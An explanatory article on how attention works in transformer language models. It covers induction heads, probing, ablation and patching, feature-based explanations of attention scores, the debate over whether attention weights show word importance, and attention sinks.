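# Attention, word importance and symbolic structure in language models

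## What do the claims about attention, word importance and symbols say?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each item in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The distinctive part of a transformer is attention, a step that updates the numbers representing one word using the numbers representing other words.

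A common description of language models is roughly that attention turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) that record which words matter and, at a higher level, the symbolic structure of the training data. This description combines several claims, some much better supported than others. Separating them requires some knowledge of how a model processes text.

### From a sentence to a prediction

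A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks that the model processes as single units. The unfinished sentence "The boats by the bank" probably becomes five tokens, one for each word. The tokenizer might split a rarer word into two or three.

The model then looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a long vector (2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba). The table has one row per vocabulary item, so at this stage "bank" gets the same embedding whether it means a riverside or a lender.

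From there on, every position in the text has a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer reads these vectors and adds to them in two steps. The first step, attention, moves information between positions. At "bank", for instance, an attention head (one unit of attention, with its own learned settings) might draw on "boats" and add numbers that push the vector towards the riverside sense. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so "boats" gets nothing from "bank". The second step is a feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which applies the same transformation to each position separately. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of research on the internals of neural networks, attention mainly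 routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

Since every layer adds to the running vector, the vector at any position after n layers is a sum:

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Here h₀ is the embedding, and aₖ and mₖ are the contributions of attention and the MLP in layer k. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. This additive form is a large part of why researchers can study a transformer component by component. But later terms depend on earlier ones. For example, layer 2 computes a₂ from a vector that already contains a₁ and m₁, so removing either of those also changes a₂.

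After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. A good model gives "are" and "were" far more probability than "is" and "was", even though the nearest noun, "bank", is singular. Attention must therefore have carried information about "boats" to the position of "bank", since no other part of the model moves information between positions.

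The model's weights are the numbers in its embedding table, attention heads and MLPs that determine how it processes text. They start out random, and training adjusts them. At each position in an enormous body of text, the training program takes the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token and computes a penalty of −log p. If that token is "were" and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, the penalty is about 1.39; at 0.5 it would be about 0.69. The program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Developers usually train the model further to turn it into an assistant, which adjusts the same weights.

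During next-token training, no one labels the important words or marks the subject of a sentence. If something like word importance or grammar develops inside a model, it developed because it helped with prediction, or as a by-product.

### Three claims in one description

The vector claim is that attention builds vectors for words in context. This is close to how the models work, except that the vectors are for tokens rather than words, and the MLPs do much of the building. What the finished vectors contain is a separate and much harder question.

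According to the importance claim, these vectors, or the attention that produced them, record which words matter. A standard encyclopedia definition describes attention as "a method that determines the importance of" each component in a sequence relative to the others, with weights on the words representing that importance in language processing. At every position, each attention head gives each available token a weight between 0 and 1, and these weights add up to 1. They are activations, computed afresh for each text, unlike the weights that training fixes. Calling them "importance" is an interpretation, however. Each weight describes one head, in one layer, at one position, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of heads. Showing that the model's output would change without a given word requires separate evidence.

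The claim about symbols is that the model as a whole captures a symbolic structure of its dataset. This is the most ambitious of the claims and the vaguest. "Symbolic" has to mean more than "orderly" here. Roughly, it means that the structure has separate elements that can move between positions and remain the same elements. Because the claim covers the entire network, including the MLPs, evidence about attention can't settle it alone.

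These claims don't imply one another. For example, a model could have clear symbolic structure even if its attention weights were a poor guide to which words mattered.

### The structure of the data and the structure of the text

"Its dataset" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the training data or the text the model is processing. The weights can store regularities in the training data, such as the order of the weekdays, and keep them from one text to the next. The structure of the current text, such as which noun is the subject of a sentence, exists only in activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes that text.

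Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, found a structure learned in training and a structure supplied by the prompt in the same set of vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. Earlier research had shown that language models learn in training to arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. Park and colleagues placed the seven days on a new ring in random order and gave the model a long list of neighbouring pairs from that ring. They then averaged the model's vectors for each day and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which those averages varied most.

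The two largest directions still showed the calendar's ring, and the third and fourth showed the new one. Given enough pairs, the model predicted neighbours on the new ring well, even though the calendar's ring was still more prominent.

So the model stored the weekday order in its weights and represented the shuffled order in its activations. The weights contributed only a general ability to build the second ring from examples, and that ring would not carry over to the next prompt.

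When the words had no such prior order, the largest directions could come to reflect the prompt's structure. Park and colleagues placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a square grid and gave the model a random walk over it, a sequence in which each word is a grid neighbour of the one before. As the walk grew longer, the vectors for the words rearranged themselves into a grid. In a similar test with a ring, the vectors for "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as expected for two fruits. By layer 26 they were on nearly opposite sides, matching the words' positions on the prompt's ring.

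The symbol claim, taken literally, is about structure like that of the weekdays. Much of the evidence people offer for it concerns structure the model builds while reading, which doesn't show that the weights hold a symbolic copy of the training data.

### Probing, ablation and patching

A ring in a plot shows that a researcher can find the ring, but not that the model uses it. Most disputes in this field are about whether models use the structures that researchers can find in them.

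**Probing** is the usual way to find out what information a vector contains. A researcher collects activations from many sentences, labels each with some property (say, whether the subject is singular or plural), and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the property is decodable at that point in the network. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review by Yonatan Belinkov, notes that people have also taken good probe results as a sign of high-quality representations, and poor results as a sign that the property is absent. Both inferences are unsafe, because a weak probe can miss information that is there, and a powerful one can compute the property from other information. To guard against the second problem, a researcher can use a control task, which means training the same probe on random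 labels and counting only the margin by which it does better on the real ones.

Even a clean probing result shows only that the information is available. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained a network to say whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, so "b" and "ba" match but "b" and "ab" don't. They inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, somewhere after the first character. The c didn't affect the answer, so the network didn't need to track it to do the task. Yet a probe could detect from the network's vectors, well above chance, whether a string contained a c.

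The probe found more information about the irrelevant letter in larger networks than in smaller ones, though both did the task equally well. This suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason the networks retained it.

The same thing happened with real sentences. Ravichander and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with any answer. Probes still recovered tense with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and models trained on mixed tenses scored about the same. Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings. When the models started from random embeddings, accuracy fell to between 61 and 63%. These models were simple word-averaging or recurrent networks, which are older designs than the transformer, but on any architecture, recovering information with a probe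 doesn't show that the task requires it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) makes the same point about current models, noting that probing measures whether information is available and that the residual stream holds more than the next-token predictions reveal.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) report a transformer counterpart, using the word grids of Park and colleagues with four openly available models. The vectors again took on the shape of the grid. The prompt then gave word pairs that followed a rule, such as "two steps down", and the models had to apply the rule to a new case. On the smaller grid they got only about 40% right. When the prompt included every word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" in a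 given context if it can be decoded there but has no causal role in the response, and "deployable" if it has one.

**Ablation** tests for that causal part by removing part of the model's computation. The researcher replaces a component's output with zeros or its average value, or erases one direction from a vector, and checks whether the model still does the task. A collapse in performance suggests that the model needed what was removed. Barez and colleagues list ways this test can mislead. Networks often have redundant pathways, so unchanged performance doesn't prove that the information was unused. Erasure can also leave traces of the information behind, or lower performance by damaging neighbouring information.

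Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, combined ablation with a probe on nearly the same grid task. They put up to 32 worked demonstrations before the question, each with fruit names newly placed on the grid, and accuracy rose. A probe recovered the grid about equally well with and without the demonstrations. They then erased the directions that the probe relied on, retraining it and erasing again over 20 rounds to catch leftover copies, and compared the damage with that from erasing equally many random directions. The extra damage from losing the grid was greater when the prompt included demonstrations, so the model used the grid more then, even though the information was about equally readable without them. The model still used the grid only partially, and Matsutani and colleagues say that some of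 the improvement came from shortcuts such as ruling out candidate answers.

**Patching** replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. For example, a researcher might run the model on "The boats by the bank" and on "The boat by the bank", then repeat the first run with one activation copied from the second. The researcher then measures the change in a score, such as how strongly the model prefers "were" to "was". If the preference flips to "was", the copied activation carried the number of the subject in a form that the rest of the network uses. Patching is a more specific test than ablation because the researcher has to predict which way the output will move.

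Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, applied patching to random walks over two competing graphs. Copying residual-stream vectors from a clean prompt at a late layer transferred almost all of that prompt's preference for its own graph. This result is causal, but it is weak evidence about how the model arrived at its prediction, because near the top of the network the residual-stream vector is already close to being the prediction. A successful patch at an early or middle layer is harder to achieve and gives stronger evidence.

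Researchers often use these interventions to assemble a circuit, a set of components that together produce some behaviour. Ideally, a circuit would be small, necessary for the behaviour and sufficient to produce it. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits rarely meet all three criteria, and a typical one explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

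## How does attention relate one word to another?

Attention is older than the transformer. In 2014, most neural translation systems compressed a whole sentence into one vector of fixed length, from which a second network wrote the translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this vector was a bottleneck, because quality fell on long sentences. Their system kept a vector for every source word and took a new weighted average of those vectors before producing each word of the translation. In English-to-French tests of models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8. Their paper, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, already described a weight as something that "reflects the importance" of a source position. The network still read the sentence one word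 at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which removed this word-by-word reading and let the words of a sentence attend directly to one another.

### One head, step by step

Take the sentence "The cat that chased the dog slept", and imagine a head that brings information about the subject to the verb. At each position i, the head starts from the residual-stream vector xᵢ and multiplies it by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors:

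qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ  kᵢ = W_K xᵢ  vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

Roughly, the query qᵢ describes what kind of token would be useful to position i, the key kᵢ describes what kind of token is there, and the value vᵢ is what the head passes on when another position reads from i. These roles follow from how the head uses the vectors and aren't assigned by training. In the original transformer, xᵢ had 512 entries, and each of the eight heads in a layer used queries, keys and values of 64 entries.

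The head next scores the query at "slept" against each key. The score is their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) divided by the square root of d, the number of entries in a query or key. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives the attention weights.

Here is the calculation with d = 2 and invented numbers. The query at "slept" is (2, 0). The table leaves out "the", "that" and "slept" itself to keep it short, but a real head would score them too.

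| Word | Key | Dot product | Divided by √2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.9 | 0.77 | (0, 1) |
| chased | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | (1, 0) |
| dog | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.1 | 0.19 | (0, −1) |

The head's result is the weighted sum of the values:

0.77 × (0, 1) + 0.05 × (1, 0) + 0.19 × (0, −1) ≈ (0.05, 0.58)

This is mostly the value of "cat", partly cancelled by the value of "dog". Even "chased", with a dot product of zero, contributes a little, because softmax gives every finite score a positive weight.

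Finally, a fourth learned matrix, W_O, expands the result to the length of the residual stream, and the head adds it to the vector at "slept". The other heads in the layer do the same in parallel with their own matrices.

For all positions at once, the formula for a head is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are matrices whose rows are the queries, keys and values, with one row per position. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ is a square table that holds the dot product of every query with every key. Softmax turns each row of that table into weights, and multiplying by V gives one weighted sum of values per position. Multiplication by W_O comes afterwards.

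Attention scores are divided by √d to help training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With 64 entries, scores would typically have a magnitude of around 8, and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one position. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the training signal then becomes too small to learn from. Dividing by √64, or 8, reduces the typical magnitude to around 1.

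In models that generate text, a causal mask prevents an attention head from using positions after the current one. It sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are exactly zero.

### Word order

Apart from the mask, the formula doesn't depend on the tokens' positions. If the sentence were "The dog that chased the cat slept", a first-layer head with no information about position would compute the same query at "slept" and the same keys for "dog" and "cat" as before. It would still give "cat" the higher weight, although the dog is now the one that slept.

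Models therefore need some encoding of position. Vaswani and colleagues added a vector of sines and cosines, different for each position, to every embedding. Learned position vectors worked about equally well. Rotary encoding, a common method today, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so that the score depends on the distance between the two. If a query and a key are both (2, 0) before rotation and the angle is θ per position, their dot product at distance r is 4 cos(rθ). Real models rotate many pairs of entries, using many angles.

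But position alone wouldn't identify the subject, because both animals come before "slept" and "dog" is closer. For "cat" to have the better key, earlier layers must already have added something to its vector that marks it as the subject of the main clause.

### Where a head reads and what it copies

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic showed that a head's calculation separates into two parts. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, multiplied out the matrices, which gives (with the scaling put back in):

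score from i to j = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ / √d

output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that position i gives to position j. The query and key matrices appear only in the score, so this query-key circuit determines which positions the head reads from. The value and output matrices appear only in the second line, so this value-output circuit determines what the head copies from them. If a researcher fixes the weights Aᵢⱼ at their values from one run, the rest of the head is linear, which makes the copying much easier to analyse than the choice of position.

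The separation also explains some odd mistakes. Elhage and colleagues studied tiny transformers with no MLPs, some with only one layer. In a one-layer model, a head might attend from "in" back to "keep" to help predict "keep in mind", and from "at" back to "keep" to help predict "keep at bay". It copies the same information from "keep" in both places, so it also has to raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The researchers often found such mistakes.

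### How heads build on one another

A head in a later layer reads vectors that earlier heads have changed. An earlier head that changes the input to the later head's queries or keys affects which positions the later head attends to. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-composition or K-composition. In V-composition, the earlier head changes the input to the values, so the later head passes on information that has already moved once. For example, two heads that each copy from the previous token can together move information two positions along, as if they were a single head.

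The best-known product of composition is the induction head. When a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt":

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Sally" reads from "Aunt" and adds the information "the previous token was 'Aunt'" to the vector at "Sally".
2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Aunt" encodes "the current token is 'Aunt'". Its key at "Sally" encodes what the earlier head added, so the two match and the head attends to "Sally".
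3. The value-output circuit copies the identity of the token it reads from, which makes "Sally" more likely as the next token.

This is K-composition, and it needs at least two layers because the key at "Sally" in the first layer contains no information about the word before it.

To test this account, Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. The usual statistics of English don't help with such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. The weights store a rule that works for nearly any pair of tokens, while the pair itself exists only in the activations for that text. After publication, the team corrected a software bug and found that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, not just the previous one.

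### How much do induction heads matter?

Language models generally predict better the further they are into a text, which is a form of in-context learning. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads produce most of this improvement. They defined an induction head as an attention head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one and raises the probability of the token it attends to.

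"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as the gap between a model's average penalty at the 50th token of a text and at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this gap jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A gap of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period, and neither change happened in one-layer models.

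Predictions changed as one would expect from induction. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursley" when it came up again. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads and in-context learning could emerge together because of a common cause. Models may be learning at that point to combine heads across layers, which could make other mechanisms possible too. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous position. This replaced the previous-token head, so induction heads could form in a single layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all of their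 in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

Later ablations extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models with MLPs. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers set the output of every induction head to zero while models learned artificial token sequences from the prompt. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights then performed at chance. One with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance, so it had some other way of doing part of the task. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

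In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed theoretically how induction heads form in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task. They found that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the text length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

### Why a head attends where it does

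Ablation can show that a head matters, but it doesn't explain why the head attends to one token rather than another. Recent explanations use features, which are properties of the input that a model represents, often as directions in its activation space. Researchers commonly find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, plus an error.

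A score multiplies one position's vector by another's, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σₚ Σᵣ uₚ tᵣ sₚᵣ + remainder

Here uₚ is the strength of feature p at the query position, tᵣ is the strength of feature r at the key position, and sₚᵣ is how strongly that pair raises or lowers the score. The remainder covers constant terms and whatever the features don't capture. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) shows that sₚᵣ depends only on the model's weights. Training therefore fixes which pairs attract attention, and the text determines which of those pairs are present.

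Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). Their prompt mentioned visiting Aunt Sally and ended with a second "Aunt", which the model completed with "Sally". The heads that carried "Sally" forward had high scores because they favoured names in general and also names of aunts and uncles. An earlier group of heads had moved the information from "Aunt" to "Sally". Their scores came mostly from pairing a "first name" feature at "Sally" with a "title before a name" feature at "Aunt". So this circuit has the same two stages as the textbook induction head, but it matches on categories as well as on exact tokens.

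Kamath and colleagues then weakened the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only where it entered the query-key circuits of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. Fewer than half as many were enough when they held the attention of the other heads fixed.

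Scores can also depend on a relation between two words. When the prompt asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads had higher scores when the colour on the query side suited the banana on the key side, and others had higher scores when it didn't. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear sign of this. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones on the query side changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". In this case the attention weight reflects whether two words fit together rather than how much either of them matters.

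In another example, the model was asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small) and answered "grand" (big). Weakening the "opposite" features on the query side made it predict "petit" or its synonyms instead. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports something similar for a model with extra training to make its attention sparse. The query features behind an attention link that turned "large" into "small" included ones for quantity, comparison and contrast.

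Feature pairs can also explain looser forms of induction. In *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a head at the rhyme word "gleam" attended to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hadn't appeared before. The query side had a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key side had one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The value-output circuit copied the line break, as it would in an ordinary induction head.

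Luger and colleagues also found a head that attends to the odd one out. They wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in a certain country when only four are. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

This head was much harder to interpret on ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a". An earlier head had copied Zambia-related features to that position. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head was therefore responding to the mismatch between the two countries, which the word "a" alone would not reveal.

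In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) studied feature pairs without a sparse autoencoder. They gave Llama 3.1-8B lists of words from several categories, followed by a request for one category, such as the fruits. They chose heads that attend to the words in the requested category. For each category, they averaged the products of queries and keys over matching words, then subtracted the same average over words that didn't match. With five categories, each difference reduced to one direction on the query side and one on the key side.

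Swapping two words' components along these directions moved attention, for example from a fruit to an animal, far more than swapping random components did. It didn't move all the attention, so the heads were also using something else. The method also requires researchers to choose in advance which property to look for, and Lee and colleagues point out that a model's own features may not match the properties researchers choose.

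All these explanations are partial. A score can depend on a great many pairs of features. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, there are 10,000 pairs. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) simplifies the problem by describing attention with rules that use one feature at each token, though it acknowledges that real scores may depend on several at once. Explaining a score also doesn't fully explain the attention weight, which depends on the scores of all the competing positions.

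One head can also do several unrelated jobs. Luger and colleagues describe a head that attends from one line break to the previous one and links the two halves of long words and the two tokens of years such as 1776. Its strong attention to years stopped at 1986, a cutoff that was not apparent from the attention patterns or the feature pairs.

### Is a transformer a sequence model?

Recurrent networks, which came before the transformer, carried a running state from word to word. In *The Unstoppable Rise of Computational Linguistics in Deep Learning*, Henderson (2020) argues that attention-based models are not sequence models in this sense, and calls them "induced-structure models" because they infer a structure of relations among the tokens of each text.

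A single vector that records only that red, blue, a square and a triangle are present can't distinguish a red square and a blue triangle from a red triangle and a blue square. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so the properties of different things can stay apart, and the number of vectors grows with the text. The model also applies the same matrices to every vector, so a rule it learns at one position works at other positions, as the induction head's rule does.

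On this view, word order is just another input. Position encodings supply it as a feature of each token, and the model may or may not use it. Without them, a layer would hold what Henderson calls a "bag of vectors", whose numbering is arbitrary. Each head can learn to pick out its own type of relation from pairs of vectors. Lower layers have to encode these relations in the vectors so that higher layers can recover them by comparing two vectors at a time, because the model doesn't store them as separate objects.

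Henderson writes about relations and structure, but one can also picture the result as a graph in which tokens are the points and attention weights are the links, with a separate set of links for each head. A transformer computes such a structure itself for every text, whereas in older language software a linguist or a parsing program often supplied it.

The findings on feature pairs fit this account well, since the banana and odd-one-out heads respond to relations between two vectors. But the causal mask is a problem for the strongest version of the claim. In a text generator, attention at "cat" can't use information from the later word "slept", whatever the position encodings contain, so part of the word order is built into the architecture. The "bag of vectors" better describes models like BERT, which process a whole text in both directions and which Henderson discusses at length.

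The graph also differs from the structures that linguists draw. Its links vary in strength, because softmax gives every available token some weight. As the Zambian "a" shows, a link between two tokens may have little to do with the words themselves. The tokenizer fixes the graph's points in advance, so the model doesn't learn them. Henderson accepts that the relations heads learn don't exactly match those of linguistic theory, but sees clear signs in studies of BERT that attention learns to extract linguistic relations.

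## Do attention weights show which words matter?

In the worked example, "The cat that chased the dog slept", one head gave "cat" a weight of 0.77 at "slept". That weight only sets the share of "cat" in the mixture of values that the head passes on. The values carry content, such as information about the subject, and no entry in the resulting vector records that "cat" mattered. So attention doesn't turn text into vectors of word importance.

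A researcher can treat attention weights as a record of how important each word is. Whether this works depends on what "importance" means, and people use the term in at least four ways.

### Four meanings of importance

One meaning is a word's share of a head's reading. The attention weight measures this by definition, so nobody disputes it.

Another is the size of a word's contribution, which depends on the value vector as well as the weight. Suppose the value of "cat" were (0, 0) instead of (0, 1). Its weight would still be 0.77, because weights depend only on queries and keys, but the head's result would be:

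0.77 × (0, 0) + 0.05 × (1, 0) + 0.19 × (0, −1) = (0.05, −0.19)

"Cat" now contributes nothing, and "dog" supplies most of the result with a quarter of the weight.

Importance can also mean causal effect, which is how much the model's output would change if the word were missing or different. A large contribution may have no effect on the output, because later layers may not use it or other heads may supply the same information. A word that contributes nothing can also have an effect. If a researcher deleted the "cat" with the zero value, softmax would divide its weight between the other two words. The weight on "chased" would rise to 0.20 and the weight on "dog" to 0.80, and the head's result would grow to (0.20, −0.80).

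Finally, a word can be informative in general. Search engines have long given rare words more weight than words like "the", which appear in nearly every document. Unlike an attention weight, which applies to one text, this kind of importance describes a word across a whole corpus.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, looked for this last kind in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. They ranked words from most common to rarest and compared this ranking with each word's average attention weight and with the average length of its value vector after multiplication by W_O. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.75 for vector length and 0.06 for attention weight. When punctuation and BERT's special marker tokens were excluded, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. This suggests that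 BERT gives common words less influence, but mostly through the value vectors.

### The "attention is not explanation" dispute

In the 2010s, papers often shaded the words in a text that received the most attention and presented the shading as an explanation of the model's decision. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on tasks such as judging film reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions. In their main models, a recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced a vector for each word, one attention layer took a weighted average of those vectors, and an output layer made the prediction.

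Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of word importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

They ranked the words in each text by attention weight and by how much deleting each word changed the output. Kendall's correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, averaged between 0.05 and 0.44 depending on the dataset and class. Attention weights agreed about as poorly with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each word's input. In simpler models, where each vector held information about only its own word, the correlation with gradients was much higher, between 0.48 and 0.84. The recurrent network therefore probably caused the poor agreement, because it had mixed information from other words into each vector before the attention step.

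For the other test, they kept the word vectors fixed and searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but barely changed the output (by at most 0.01 in text classification). They often succeeded. In one negative film review, the original attention gave the most weight to "waste" and the replacement gave the most to "was", yet the model's score was 0.01 (strongly negative) both times. Even shuffling the weights at random often made little difference. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as describing a diabetic patient. Those predictions probably depended on a few telltale words, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

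In the same year, Serrano and Smith tested in *Is Attention Interpretable?* whether attention weights correctly ranked the vectors entering the attention layer. This was an easier test than whether the weights pointed to the right words in the original text. They set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. In models that attended over sentences, erasing the highest weight changed the decision in 9 to 14% of test texts, depending on the dataset, compared with 2 to 5% for a randomly chosen weight. The weights were informative, but most decisions stayed the same without the top-weighted sentence.

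Redundancy could explain this, since several sentences in a long text may each be enough to reveal its topic. Serrano and Smith therefore erased items one at a time from the top of a ranking until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared the attention ranking with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model that mixed information between words before attention, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In models without that mixing, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better, which again suggests that mixing is the main problem.

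Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's results on agreement but rejected the premise that different weights must give different predictions. The component that computes a model's attention weights is trained together with the rest of the network, so weights that a researcher sets by hand, separately for each text, may be ones that no trained model would produce. The film reviews also averaged 179 tokens, which the model reduced to a single score, so many sets of weights were bound to give the same score. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

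They first trained models with equal weights on every word. On two news datasets, this barely lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1 (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them). The models hardly needed attention for those tasks, so results on those datasets couldn't show whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained entire models to copy the original model's predictions while attending to different words. This also worked, although the new weights couldn't differ from the originals as much as Jain and Wallace's had without changing the predictions. To test whether the new weights were as good as the originals, Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed each set on a simple network that processed every word in isolation. On the diabetes notes, this network had an F1 of 0.753 with the original weights, 0.699 with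 weights it learned itself, 0.503 with the new weights and 0.404 with equal weights. The new weights were also much worse than the originals for film reviews and single sentences, but just as good for a dataset on anaemia.

So the learned weights weren't arbitrary, and they carried some information about which words were useful for the task. But the copycat models also showed that part of the original complaint was right, since two models can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a recent review, also concludes that a model's output doesn't uniquely identify its attention.

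All of these models were small classifiers, mostly recurrent, with one or two attention layers, so the exact figures are weak evidence about a transformer with dozens of layers and hundreds of heads. Mixing is still a problem in transformers, because every attention layer after the first takes in vectors that earlier layers have mixed. An example is the information about Zambia at an apparently irrelevant "a".

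### Attention sinks

A further problem in large language models is that many heads give most of their attention weight to the first token, which is often just a marker that the software adds to the start of every prompt. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that 46% of heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters gave this token an average weight of at least 0.8, as did 78% of heads in the version with 405 billion.

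Researchers had noticed something similar by 2019 and called it "null attention" or a "no-op" (an operation that does nothing). Xiao and colleagues introduced the name "attention sink" in 2023 while studying models that attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. They found that these models performed properly only if they also kept the first few tokens.

*Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that Xiao and colleagues attributed the heavy attention to the first token to softmax. A head's weights have to add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant, the weight must go somewhere. The first token is always available because the causal mask lets every later position attend to it.

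This does little harm if the first token's value is small. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are short too, which should reduce the scores, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, which keeps the scores high. The first token is therefore much like the "cat" with the zero value, which contributed nothing itself and reduced the weight on everything else.

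Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B, a Google model, that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token has the shortest, so the head is more or less switched off when it puts a high weight on the first token.

Barbero and colleagues argue that models need so many idle heads to prevent over-mixing. Attention averages information across positions, and after many layers of averaging the vectors could become too similar to be useful. To test this in Gemma 7B, they changed one word of a prompt, for example from "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the change affected the vectors at other positions. The effect spread much further when they removed the marker at the start. Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts. Small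 models that they trained on 128 tokens at a time had almost no sinks, and those trained on longer texts had many more. This account is compatible with the softmax account, which explains why an idle head has to put its weight somewhere but not why idleness is useful.

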